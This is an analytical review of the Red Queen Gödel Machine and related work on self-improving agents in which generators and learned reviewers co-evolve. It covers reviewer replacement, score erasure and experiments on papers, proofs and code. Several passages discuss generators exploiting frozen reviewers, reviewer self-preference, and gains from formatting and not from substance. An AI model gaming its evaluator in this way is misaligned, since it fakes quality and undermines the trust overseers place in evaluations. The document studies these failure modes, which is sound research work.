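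When HGM could use the benchmarks' own scores, it reached 42.6% on the office tasks and 56.4% on banking. A reliable signal therefore helped far more than a changing reviewer without one. The comparison does not show how much an anchor helps, because Lin and colleagues did not run the Red Queen search with its labels. The benchmarks' scores are also a stronger signal than an anchor, since they show whether the agent succeeded at the exact task it is working on.

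Lin and colleagues' own method reached 37.0% and 49.5% without trusted labels. Its reviewer uses tools to inspect the agent's work, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet instead of only checking its headings. A language model with fixed instructions compares the new and old reviewers' reports on the same work, looking at how well the evidence supports each. The new reviewer replaces the old one only if it wins with the reports shown in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever comes first. Without the tool-based inspection, the score on the office tasks fell to 34.3%.

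### Paying the reviewer only for confirmed errors

A developer can go further and make every reward for rejection depend on evidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a reviewer, which they call a critic, to name a specific error in each output. An outside validator then checks whether the error is real:

critic's reward = 1 if the validator confirms the error, 0 if not

generator's reward = 0 if the validator confirms the error, 1 if not

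This design treats an output as correct only if it meets every requirement. R(c) is 1 if the output meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise. The ideal reward is the lowest value of R(c) over all requirements, so a single failure makes it 0. Checking every requirement may take a lot of work, as with each fact in a biography, or be impossible, as with every input a program might receive. The critic therefore learns to guess where the output is most likely to fail, so that the validator can check only a few points.

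In the first experiment, language models wrote short biographies, and the validator used Wikipedia to check the facts that the critic questioned. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but called the validator 439,000 times, while RLAC called it 77,000 times. Accuracy first fell slightly, to 64.1%, because the untrained critic often raised trivial or mistaken objections and the generator learned little from them.

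RLAC's critic gains nothing by objecting to a correct statement, and the generator keeps its reward. Under Q, a reviewer earns credit for rejecting any paper in the pool, whether or not it can identify a flaw. A reviewer could therefore do well on the pool just by recognising machine-written text, which would not help RLAC's critic. The critic also cannot make up for false objections by being right elsewhere, as a reviewer can when its score averages several rates.

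Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones to test how much the results depend on it. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% it had before any training. They also tried keeping the critic frozen while the generator trained. This generator got a slightly higher share of facts right than the full method's (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it did so by claiming less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 for the full method and 19.6 before training. The share of correct facts can therefore be misleading, because a critic that looks only for errors does not detect what a text leaves out.

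In the second experiment, the critic proposed tests that a program might fail. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while with a live critic, which kept learning, it stayed above 39%. Some decline is expected as the programs improve, but the programs trained against the live critic improved more. The final difference was only two problems on HumanEval, a standard test of 164 programming problems, where the live critic's generator solved 93.3% and the frozen critic's 92.1%.

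A paper reviewer could use this design for objections that an outside check can settle. A validator could check whether a cited work exists, whether a number in the abstract matches the results, or whether the code produces the reported figures, but not whether an idea is original or important. A second model could assess objections about originality or importance, as one assessed the objections of Shao and colleagues' proof reviewer, but its judgment would not be an outside check. A developer would still need human labels for these objections, even though those labels are noisy.

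## When the reviewer is replaced and which old scores are erased

A search could switch to a better reviewer as soon as one appears, but each new reviewer applies a new standard. A writer whose papers the old reviewer accepted 60% of the time may be no better than one whose papers the new reviewer accepts 40% of the time. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *who evaluates the evaluator*: "Let the target wander and 'improvement' stops meaning anything." Keeping the same reviewer avoids this problem, but the generator can then outgrow that reviewer. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a news article about the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Alex Iacob says that a fixed test "becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

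The system divides its search into epochs. The reviewer stays frozen during each epoch, and the system can replace it only at the checkpoints between epochs. This compromise resembles a school course in which the teacher holds the level steady until the students have mastered it, then raises it. The "Red Queen" in the system's name refers to Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species evolve against one another and not towards a fixed standard of fitness.

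### From one checkpoint to the next

Each version in the archive is a workspace that contains both a writer and a reviewer, along with the program that edits them. The search therefore breeds new reviewers alongside new writers, and a single edit can change both. The archive may hold hundreds of reviewers, but only the frozen one's verdicts count towards the writers' records. As Iacob and colleagues set it out, the search goes through these steps:

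1. It freezes the current reviewer until the next checkpoint.
2. It either breeds a new version or tests an existing one. It breeds when the archive holds no more than N^0.6 versions, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 63 versions after 1,000 tests and 284 after 12,288.
3. To run a test, it picks a version and then whichever of its roles has fewer results. If that is the writer, the writer drafts a paper and the frozen reviewer accepts or rejects it. If it is the reviewer, the reviewer judges a paper from the anchor or the pool, and the search records whether the verdict was right.
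4. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with every challenger that has at least five results on the anchor, using cautious estimates of the combined score.
5. If no challenger scores higher, the reviewer stays and the search deletes nothing. A tie also keeps the reviewer, because a replacement would throw away results for no gain.
6. If a challenger scores higher, the papers that the old reviewer accepted become the new pool. The search freezes the winner, deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the rankings.

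The search repeats these steps until its budget runs out. Writers from different epochs faced different reviewers, so the search can't identify the best writer of the whole run. Iacob and colleagues instead pick the best writer from each epoch and compare them afterwards using a fixed panel of reviewers.

### Why 40 out of 50 beats 8 out of 10

A challenger may have judged far fewer papers than the current reviewer, so its raw accuracy could owe more to luck. The search therefore replaces each raw rate with an estimate that the true rate probably exceeds:

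cautious estimate = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + correct verdicts, 1 + wrong verdicts)

The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible true accuracy is given the results, if every accuracy from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand. There is a 5% probability that the true accuracy lies below the distribution's 5% quantile.

| Correct verdicts | Raw accuracy | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
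| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.530 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.690 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.607 |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.717 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.636 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.729 |

A reviewer that is right barely more than half the time could still judge 8 out of 10 papers correctly, but it would be very unlikely to get 40 out of 50. A challenger with only the minimum five results can't replace a reviewer with 40 out of 50, even if all five verdicts are correct. This caution can delay a good challenger, since one with 9 out of 10 wouldn't replace that reviewer until it had kept up the same rate for another ten papers.

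A challenger can still win by luck, since a score of 8 out of 8 beats 40 out of 50. As with the metrics in Double Ratchet, this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. The 5% quantile limits the error for a reviewer chosen in advance, but the limit is weaker for a reviewer picked because it scored best among many. More tests would probably expose the mistake, and the search could correct it at a later checkpoint.

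Once there is a pool, the combined score uses a separate such estimate for good anchor papers, bad anchor papers and pooled papers. A reviewer with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 in each group scores 0.530, and one with 40 out of 50 in each group scores 0.690. A challenger therefore needs a reasonable number of results in all three groups to score well.

### Deleting the old reviewer's verdicts

Suppose a lenient reviewer has accepted 90 of writer A's 100 papers when a stricter one replaces it. The new reviewer accepts 10% of A's papers and 30% of those by writer B, who has no earlier record. If the search kept the old verdicts, A's acceptance rate after ten more papers would be 83% (91 of 110), far above B's 30%. A's rate would fall to B's only after 300 papers under the new reviewer, and until then the search would keep favouring A even though the new reviewer accepts B's papers more often.

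To avoid this, the system labels each result with the reviewer and pool it depended on. When the reviewer is replaced, the system deletes the old reviewer's verdicts on writers and all results from the old pool. It keeps reviewers' results on the anchor and, in searches on code, the benchmark's test results. Iacob and colleagues call this selective erasure. They considered converting old scores to the new reviewer's scale instead, but this would still mix the judgments of different reviewers.

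The papers are kept, so the new reviewer can judge them without the writers having to draft new ones. The search rescores only the versions it returns to, rather than the whole archive at once. Until its papers are rescored, a writer may have no valid score, so graphs of the best writer's score drop when the reviewer is replaced, even though the papers haven't become worse.

Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of erasing old verdicts by running a control search that kept them. They measured the rank correlation between the order of versions before and after each reviewer replacement, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In the control, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above, so changing the reviewer barely altered which versions the search favoured. In the main searches, which deleted the old verdicts, the correlation settled well below 1.

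The new reviewers seem to have had different preferences from the old ones, because the old order of writers did not return as new verdicts accumulated. Deleting results also makes a ranking noisier, which would lower the correlation even if both reviewers preferred the same writers, but that effect should gradually fade with more verdicts.

The comparison is imperfect because the control ran on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and the main searches ran on GPT-5.5. We also have less evidence that erasure produces a better reviewer. A search with the full method on Nemotron ended with a reviewer that scored 95.0% on the anchor, compared with 92.9% for the control, each with a margin of error of about ten points. However, as outdated verdicts piled up, the control stopped replacing its reviewer and kept returning to the same versions.

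Erasing scores leaves every version in the archive, so the search doesn't start over. In the search on papers, the leading line of descent survived a reviewer replacement, while the other top versions changed places. But the archive can still reflect an outdated reviewer's preferences, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. Its versions descend from parents that did well under earlier reviewers, and a promising writer that those reviewers scored poorly may have few descendants or none.

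### Why checkpoints get further apart

Frequent replacements would force the search to spend much of its budget repeating old tests. Iacob and colleagues therefore place checkpoints at doubling intervals, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 tests. In the worst case, every checkpoint brings a replacement and the search has to redo every earlier result. The total is then:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 results

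More generally, if each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the one before, the total is at most ρ/(ρ − 1) times the budget. With doubling, that is twice the budget, or 24,576 results for a search of 12,288 tests. If the search could replace its reviewer after every test and had to redo everything each time, the total would be:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 12,288 = 75,503,616 results

Doubling keeps the worst case low because it puts few checkpoints late in the search, as well as few overall. A checkpoint after every 1,000 tests would mean only 12 checkpoints, compared with 14 under doubling, but the worst case would be 78,000 results, nearly five times as many. The actual number should be well below these limits because results on the anchor are kept, a checkpoint without a replacement deletes nothing, and the search rescores only the versions it returns to.

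Doubling puts many checkpoints too early to do much good. The first three can't lead to a replacement, because no challenger can have five results after four tests. The last two epochs, however, each cover 4,096 tests, a third of the budget. If a writer learns to exploit the frozen reviewer just after test 8,192, the search will reward it for doing so until the run ends.

Iacob and colleagues see the long final epochs as an advantage because later reviewers, which should be better, guide the search for longer. That is reasonable if the later reviewers are also harder to exploit. But by then the writers have had the most practice at getting papers accepted, so a long epoch without a check may be riskier. A developer could add a few late checkpoints, but this would raise the worst case. One more after 10,240 tests, for example, would raise it from 16,383 results to 26,623.

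### What the theory guarantees

The other half of the system's name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. The Red Queen system evaluates each version using a measure from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that includes the results of the version's descendants. That paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine.

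Iacob and colleagues show that this theorem applies to each epoch separately. The frozen reviewer keeps the standard fixed, and erasure removes verdicts based on any other standard, so each epoch is an ordinary search with a fixed test. But the theorem describes an ideal search, whereas a real one has to estimate a version's potential from the descendants tested so far. The theorem also doesn't establish that the frozen reviewer's standard is good.

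#### What a replacement improves

The replacement rule guarantees that a new reviewer has a higher cautious score than the old one on the current anchor and pool. These scores are estimates, so the new reviewer can still be less accurate than the old one. For example, a reviewer that is right 85% of the time might have only 8 correct verdicts out of 10 so far. It would then lose to one with 40 out of 50, even if the second reviewer's true accuracy is only 80%.

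The paper also gives a guarantee for a series of replacements. If each chosen reviewer has at most a 5% chance of being worse than its cautious estimate, then the probability that all of them meet their estimates is at least 1 − 0.05 × the number of replacements. The DeepSWE search made 11 replacements, which would give a probability of at least 45%. From 20 replacements onwards, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing. The 5% limit must also hold after the search has picked the best-looking candidate, which is hard to ensure when some candidates score well by luck.

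These scores don't necessarily rise over the whole run, because each replacement also brings a new pool. Leaving estimation error aside, the adversarial reviewer in the earlier worked example has a combined score of 0.555 plus a quarter of its rejection rate on the pool. If it rejects 90% of the current pool, it scores 0.780 and may replace the current reviewer. If it then rejects only 50% of the new pool, its score drops to 0.680 although the reviewer hasn't changed. A challenger that scores 0.700 on the new pool could then replace it. Each replacement would have raised the score on the pool used at the time, but the second winner's 0.700 is lower than the first winner's 0.780.

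The theory also doesn't guarantee that accuracy on the anchor will rise, because the gain from rejecting pool outputs can outweigh a loss of accuracy on the anchor. Without a pool, a replacement can't lower the cautious estimate of anchor accuracy, but the true accuracy could still fall.

None of these results concerns the real quality of the writers' papers. Iacob and colleagues also don't prove that the writers and reviewers will eventually reach the best possible combination, and they don't give an upper bound on how much the search loses by deleting results.

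#### The assumption of an unchanging model

The guarantee within an epoch assumes that the frozen reviewer's chance of accepting any given paper stays the same, though individual verdicts may vary at random. Freezing the reviewer's instructions and code doesn't ensure this if the underlying model belongs to an outside provider. If OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 in the middle of an epoch, the early and late verdicts would in effect come from different reviewers. The system would still treat them as comparable and erase nothing, because it hadn't replaced the reviewer itself.

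Iacob and colleagues accept that the assumption can't hold strictly in practice. Besides updates by the provider, they mention tools that behave unpredictably, changes in hardware and unrecorded changes to prompts. They point out that the same problem affects any system whose developers don't control all of its software and hardware.

Anchor results are exposed to this problem for longer because the search keeps them for the whole run. If the model changed between epochs, a reviewer's 40 correct verdicts out of 50 before the update would not be comparable with a challenger's 40 out of 50 after it. A developer could check for such changes by having the same reviewer judge a few anchor papers again at every checkpoint, or prevent them by running a model with fixed weights on their own machines.

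## What the experiments on papers, proofs and code found

The theory covers how the search picks a reviewer, so only experiments can show whether the generators improve. Iacob and colleagues ran searches on papers, mathematical proofs and code, along with a smaller experiment on robot control.

### The searches and their baseline

The baseline, HGM-H, combines the self-editing agents of *Hyperagents* with the search method of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. It never changes how it scores the generators. In the search on papers, it also breeds reviewers and tests them on the anchor, but it never uses them to judge writers. Because both systems can edit the program that does the editing, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats the comparison as a test of letting the reviewer evolve. It notes that the comparison doesn't show whether the improved agents have become better at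 improving themselves. Testing this would require a rival search in which the original agent makes every edit.

| Task | What the generator does | Anchor for choosing reviewers | Held-out test of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Writes a paper from a title and abstract | 100 conference papers from the APRES collection, half of them accepted | 100 papers |
| Proofs | Solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 100 proofs with human grades from IMO-GradingBench | 20 problems |
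| Polyglot | Solves programming tasks | 100 proposed code changes from CRAVE, a set of human code reviews, half of them accepted | 166 tasks |
| DeepSWE | Makes larger changes to real software projects | 114 patches (code changes), half of which pass the tests | 28 tasks |

On both coding benchmarks, the reviewer's verdicts supplement the results of running tests. Unlike the other anchors, the DeepSWE anchor consists entirely of patches written by language models, so a reviewer can't do well on it by recognising machine-made work. Each task supplies one passing patch and one failing patch, and the failing patches passed 91% of their tests on average.

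Iacob and colleagues ran each system once on each of the four tasks, with a budget of 12,288 evaluations per search. The agents used GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, except on DeepSWE, where they used GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-5.5 searches, every agent began as a single call to the model with brief instructions, so the search produced the later checklists and grading rules. From each search, they report a "specialist", the version that did best in one role, and a "generalist", the version with the best average across roles.

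### How often reviewers accept generated papers

Each of three writers produced 100 papers from held-out titles and abstracts, and four reviewers judged them all. Two of the reviewers came from outside the experiment: a hand-written prompt from the company Sakana AI and a reviewer published with *Hyperagents*. The other two were the baseline's best reviewer and the Red Queen system's adversarial reviewer. The table also gives each reviewer's results on 100 held-out human-written papers, half of which the conference had accepted. All figures are percentages.

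| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Generalist writer's papers accepted | Specialist writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 63 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hyperagents | 73 | 25 | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Baseline (HGM-H) | 88 | 45 | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen, adversarial | 80 | 32 | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average of these four | – | – | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
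| Red Queen generalist, before the pool | 84 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Red Queen specialist | 84 | 40 | – | – | – |

The baseline reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers and between 64% and 86% of the generated ones. Iacob and colleagues divide these figures to measure its leniency:

64 ÷ 45 = 1.42

86 ÷ 45 = 1.91

They describe this as self-preference, because the reviewer and the writers run on the same model. With only 100 papers on each side, the first ratio could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 1.8. The generated papers also have no trusted labels, so the calculation can't distinguish favouritism from a correct judgment that some generated papers are better.

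The team's table includes exceptions to its general statement that fixed AI reviewers accept generated papers more readily than human ones. The Sakana prompt accepted 13% of human papers but no more than 5% of any AI writer's papers. Compared with human papers, the Hyperagents reviewer accepted the baseline writer's papers about half as often and the Red Queen writers' papers at least 1.6 times as often.

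The same caution applies to Iacob and colleagues' description of the adversarial reviewer as equally strict on AI and human work. The description fits papers by the writers from the reviewer's own search, but not generated papers in general. The reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of papers by the two Red Queen writers, but only 10% of those by the baseline writer.

#### What the higher acceptance rate means

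The specialist writer's average acceptance rate was 40.5%, which is 1.86 times the baseline writer's 21.8%. The generalist writer reached 38.8%, or 1.78 times the baseline, after about as much searching as the baseline writer (44.6 million tokens compared with 42.5 million). Finding the specialist took 221.8 million tokens, about five times as many as the generalist, and raised the acceptance rate by only 1.7 points more. That difference is well within the margin of error of 4.8 points on each average.

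The gain over the baseline is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 papers. The Hyperagents reviewer alone went from accepting 12% of papers to accepting 43%. But the stated margins of error on the averages are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 400 verdicts were independent, when they came from only 100 papers, each judged four times.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, object that the panel includes a reviewer from the system under test, and recommend reporting such results with and without it. Without this adversarial reviewer, the averages are 25.7% for the baseline writer and 43.7% for the specialist, a ratio of 1.70. The specialist's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the adversarial reviewer, though it still depends on automated reviewers, which may share the same weaknesses.

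The changes to the winning writer don't show what the reviewers were responding to. Ten edits produced this writer, and seven of them mainly concerned software, formatting or length. One extracted papers from surrounding text, and another made the writer continue from where its output had been cut off. These repairs are useful, since a reviewer could reasonably reject a paper that breaks off halfway, but they may have raised acceptance without improving the ideas or evidence. The other three edits changed the writing instructions, for instance by telling the writer to avoid prose that seeks acceptance and to keep its claims within its evidence. Iacob and colleagues do not measure how much each edit contributed.

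No person has judged whether these papers are better. Iacob and colleagues state that they showed none of them to human reviewers and submitted none to a conference. This omission matters because human experts in the CycleResearcher experiment scored the selected papers more than two points lower than the automated reviewer did.

### Whether stricter reviewing cost accuracy

On the held-out papers, accuracy fell from 84% for the generalist reviewer before the pool to 80% for the adversarial one. Iacob and colleagues say in the main text that the adversarial objective lowers accuracy by design, but they write in an appendix that the pool favoured a reviewer that rejects more AI-generated papers "without losing anchor accuracy". The appendix may refer to the validation papers that guided the search, where the result could have been different.

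Accuracy fell because the reviewer lost seven correct verdicts on good papers and gained only three on bad ones. Even if no other verdicts changed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The held-out results therefore don't establish a real fall in accuracy, but they don't support the claim that there was none either.

The baseline search, HGM-H, produced the most accurate reviewer, at 88%. It could do this without ever letting that reviewer judge the writers, because candidate reviewers get their anchor scores on human papers. Replacing the reviewer that judges the writers was therefore not necessary to obtain an accurate one, but it does mean the writers have to satisfy the new reviewer.

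### Separating the pool from reviewer replacement

The main comparison doesn't show whether the writers gained from the pool or just from having their reviewer replaced. Iacob and colleagues credit the pool, arguing that it led the search to reviewers that are harsher on generated text. Testing this would require running a search that replaces reviewers without using a pool, then having the common panel judge its writer. They ran such a search on the cheaper Nemotron 3 Super model, but report only how often the writer satisfied its own reviewer.

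| Search on papers | Writer's papers accepted by its own reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement and pool | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| Replacement, no pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| Fixed reviewer, no pool | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

By the end of the search with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. This is the clearest sign that a reviewer has stopped being useful, since no further improvement could raise the writer's score. Searches that replaced the reviewer avoided this with or without the pool, so there is better evidence that replacement keeps the search going than that the pool does.

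Replacing the reviewer also accounts for most of the apparent gain in accuracy, from 78.2% to 91.2%. The pool adds another 3.8 points, which is much less than the margins of error. These margins suggest that the three figures come from very different amounts of testing. A margin of 10.3 points around 95.0% is what 19 correct verdicts out of 20 would give, while the fixed reviewer's narrower margin implies several hundred verdicts. The replacement reviewers were the winners among many candidates, so their scores probably include some luck.

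The pool should most directly affect how often a reviewer accepts generated papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human papers and 86% of the specialist writer's, while the adversarial reviewer accepted 32% and 31%. The adversarial reviewer is clearly harsher on generated papers in particular, but an unknown part of this difference arises because the two reviewers came from separate searches. Measuring the pool's effect would require the adversarial reviewer and the one it displaced to judge the same generated papers, but the displaced reviewer was not on the panel.

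#### The same test on proofs

Iacob and colleagues ran a fuller set of comparisons on proofs, using Nemotron 3 Ultra and a smaller budget of 1,024 evaluations. The reviewers here are graders, which assign marks instead of accepting or rejecting proofs. In the final tests, which were the same for all four searches, each search's graders marked 548 proofs that people had already graded, and a common panel of three graders scored the proofs that its provers (the generators) wrote. In the "coupled" control, the search could evolve both provers and graders, but it used a fixed grader to score proofs and had no pool. The brackets give 95% intervals.

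| Search on proofs | Grader's exact agreement with human grades | Prover's average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.3% (57.6–76.9) | 3.60 (2.55–4.67) |
| No pool | 58.8% (47.6–69.8) | 3.14 (2.13–4.20) |
| No replacement | 56.0% (44.7–67.2) | 2.64 (1.74–3.55) |
| Coupled control | 65.7% (55.9–75.1) | 3.05 (2.11–4.04) |

The full method did best on both measures. Its agreement was 8.5 points higher than that of the search without a pool, but their intervals overlap from 57.6% to 69.8%, which is more than half of each. The intervals for the full method and the coupled control overlap from 57.6% to 75.1%, about nine-tenths of each. The 548 proofs address only 20 problems, and the intervals are wide because results vary so much between problems.

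Two graders can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. Because both marked the same proofs, an interval for the difference between them could be narrower than the separate intervals suggest, but Iacob and colleagues do not report one.

The coupled control also makes the pool's contribution harder to identify. It had neither a pool nor replacement, yet its grader agreed with people more often than the one from the search that had replacement but no pool. It also did almost ten points better than the search without replacement, although both kept the same grader in charge throughout. If searches this similar can differ by almost ten points, the 8.5 points attributed to the pool could also be due to chance during a search. The intervals don't include this variation because they reflect only the choice of test problems. Repeating each search several times would show how large the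 variation is.

The graders' average errors show the same pattern as their exact agreement. The full method's grader was off by an average of 0.85 marks out of 7, compared with 0.99 for the coupled control and 1.18 for the version without the pool. The intervals around these averages also overlap.

### Narrow gains on proofs

The main search on proofs used GPT-5.5 and compared its provers with an additional rival, the IMO25 pipeline. This human-designed system writes, checks and refines olympiad proofs, and it reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. Three graders marked each prover's work on 20 problems, giving 60 grades per prover.

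| Prover | Search tokens | Average score out of 7 | Marks of at least 6 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 pipeline | – | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Baseline (HGM-H) | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen generalist | 37.9 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen specialist | 88.0 million | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The Red Queen generalist did no better than the baseline. The specialist had the highest average, but its lead of 0.26 points over the IMO25 pipeline was smaller than the standard error of either score, about 0.4. The specialist produced more proofs that were nearly complete but fewer that were perfect. Its lead disappeared without the grader that evolved alongside it. In their plain-language account, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that "the wins are narrow" and that the gains appear only in longer searches.

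The grader reached its final form in two edits. The first added a procedure for identifying the necessary steps of a proof and a strict scale for awarding marks. The second had it give credit for short proofs and for solutions that differ from the reference answer, while still failing proofs with fatal gaps. This edit brought the largest single improvement in any winning lineage from the GPT-5.5 searches. The grader agreed more closely with people partly because it became less strict towards valid work, which a reward for rejection alone would not encourage.

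Iacob and colleagues single out a change to the prover as the most consequential edit to the code outside the reviewers' instructions. The prover had inherited a step that revised every draft, and the edit turned this step off by default so that sound proofs were no longer rewritten.

### Code, where tests can check the reviewer

Running a program's tests shows whether the reviewer was right about a generated patch and measures the generator more objectively. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) at low reasoning effort, and the baseline coder passed 21 (75.0%). The difference was again two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort. GPT-6 Astra in a standard coding program passed 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, averaged over four attempts per task.

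On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% of 166 tasks and the baseline coder passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. Both comparisons favour the Red Queen system, but neither margin rules out luck, especially with only one search for each system.

There is a further question about what caused the improvement in the record of the DeepSWE reviewers. The table lists the seven reviewers that replaced the initial one, in the order they took over, with their verdicts on patches from the search. The anchor score is the cautious estimate described earlier.

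| Reviewer | Anchor score | Patches judged | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 230 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 39 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 150 | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 262 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 232 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 201 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 7 (final) | 0.48 | 1,181 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The first six reviewers accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information about which coders were better. Reviewers 4 and 5 were slightly stricter with failing patches, but only by two or three patches each. Reviewer 6 had a clearly higher anchor score than its predecessors but still accepted working and failing patches at the same rate. A higher anchor score therefore did not guarantee better judgment of the generator's work, even though models also wrote the anchor's patches.

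Only the final reviewer separated the two groups, but it rejected almost two-thirds of the working patches. About 83% of the patches it accepted worked, compared with 75% of all the patches it judged. Its verdicts were right only 46% of the time, whereas accepting every patch would have been right 75% of the time. A reviewer like this can still help a search, because coders that write more working patches will tend to get more acceptances. But the signal is weak, and a coder could also gain by writing the kind of patch this reviewer accepts, whether or not it works.

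The final reviewer is unlikely to have shaped the winning coder. The search created that coder after 587 million tokens, about a fifth of its total, when only three of the 11 replacements had taken place. The stronger reviewers came later, and no coder created under them ranked higher at the end. They could still have influenced the choice among existing coders.

Reviewer evolution may also have helped the winner by improving the coder, even while the reviewer's verdicts were uninformative. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, or changed both roles. The first edit in the winning line made the reviewer look up relevant files before judging and gave the coder a checklist drawn from the task description.

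Coding agents can also improve with little or no scoring. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several changes to an agent, implement each one separately and then combine the compatible ones. The search checked only that the resulting program ran properly, not how well it solved tasks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, the agent's pass rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The original Huxley-Gödel search, which does score candidates on tasks, reached 88.3%. A model can therefore find many useful edits by reading the code, so a coder's improvement does not by itself show that its reviewer was useful.

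In any case, these results provide little evidence about the adversarial pool. Iacob and colleagues write that promotion on DeepSWE depended only on a reviewer's performance on the anchor, so the final reviewer's strictness came from learning to separate working patches from failing ones, or from other chance effects of the search.

The number of replacements is not evidence of progress either. Chen and colleagues prove that a search can keep accepting "improvements" when there are none. If it tests 99 proposals exactly as good as the starting system and accepts any that beats the current best score, it will accept an average of 4.2 by luck. Their proof assumes that each candidate gets one noisy score, whereas the Red Queen system uses cautious estimates and keeps testing. But those estimates also rise as verdicts accumulate. Iacob and colleagues attribute the first DeepSWE replacement to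 additional evidence, because the new reviewer had the same design as the old one.

### One search per result

Apart from the robot experiment, each main result comes from a single search per system. In a census of 114 studies of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues credit the Red Queen paper with held-out tests and a baseline with a matched budget, but not with repeated searches whose results are tested independently. Only 22% of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving report two or more such repetitions.

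The robot experiment did repeat its searches, five times for each method. The generator wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the final test was whether they could also teach the robot to jump. In the Red Queen searches, the researchers made the walking test harder on a fixed schedule by putting wider and wider obstacles in the robot's path. All five produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five searches that kept the walking test unchanged, and the average score was 19% higher.

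This supports the general idea of making a test harder as the generator improves. It doesn't test learned reviewers or the pool, because the researchers wrote the new tests in advance. The difference in successes is also weak evidence, because if the two failures were equally likely to occur in any of the ten searches, both would fall in the unchanged group about 22% of the time.

Repeating the larger searches would be expensive, because evaluating candidates accounts for 65–69% of the tokens in the GPT-5.5 searches. Iacob and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 for editing the agents but ran the agents on Nemotron 3 Ultra during the search. This cut the cost of finding a paper reviewer by a factor of about 13, and the resulting reviewer was nearly as accurate on held-out papers as the one from the original search. They had not tested this approach on proofs or code.

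By early December 2026, researchers had published discussions of the system's evidence but no replications of its main experiments. Lin and colleagues came closest by adapting the search to office tasks, but they removed the trusted labels that the original depends on. Ren and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the Huxley-Gödel search, compared their method with that search and cited the Red Queen system as related work. In July 2026, Iacob and colleagues described their own findings as "early results, from short search runs". The October version of their paper added DeepSWE to the evidence but still has no human judgments of the generated papers.

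## Whether earlier outputs deserve to be rejected

A reviewer earns credit for rejecting any paper in the adversarial pool, although nobody has checked whether those papers are bad. If 30 of 100 pooled papers are good, the reviewer must wrongly reject those 30 to get full marks on the pool.

The combined score is higher for a reviewer that makes this mistake. With such a pool, a reviewer that judged every paper correctly would reject 70% of the pool and score 0.925. A reviewer that judged human papers correctly and rejected the whole pool would score 1. If it also rejected 14% of the good human papers, it would score 0.93, which is still higher than the score of the reviewer that made no mistakes.

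The labels also get worse as the system gets better. A better writer produces more good papers, and a more accurate reviewer lets fewer bad ones into the pool. Suppose the displaced reviewer accepted 90% of good papers. The share of the pool that is good then depends on the writer and on how many bad papers the reviewer accepted:

| Writer's papers that are good | Pool if the reviewer accepted 50% of bad papers | Pool if it accepted 10% of bad papers |
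|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% good | 50% good |
| 40% | 55% good | 86% good |

Treating every output in the pool as bad is therefore a fair approximation when a weak writer faces a lenient reviewer, but becomes a poor one later.

### Evidence that machine-made work can be good

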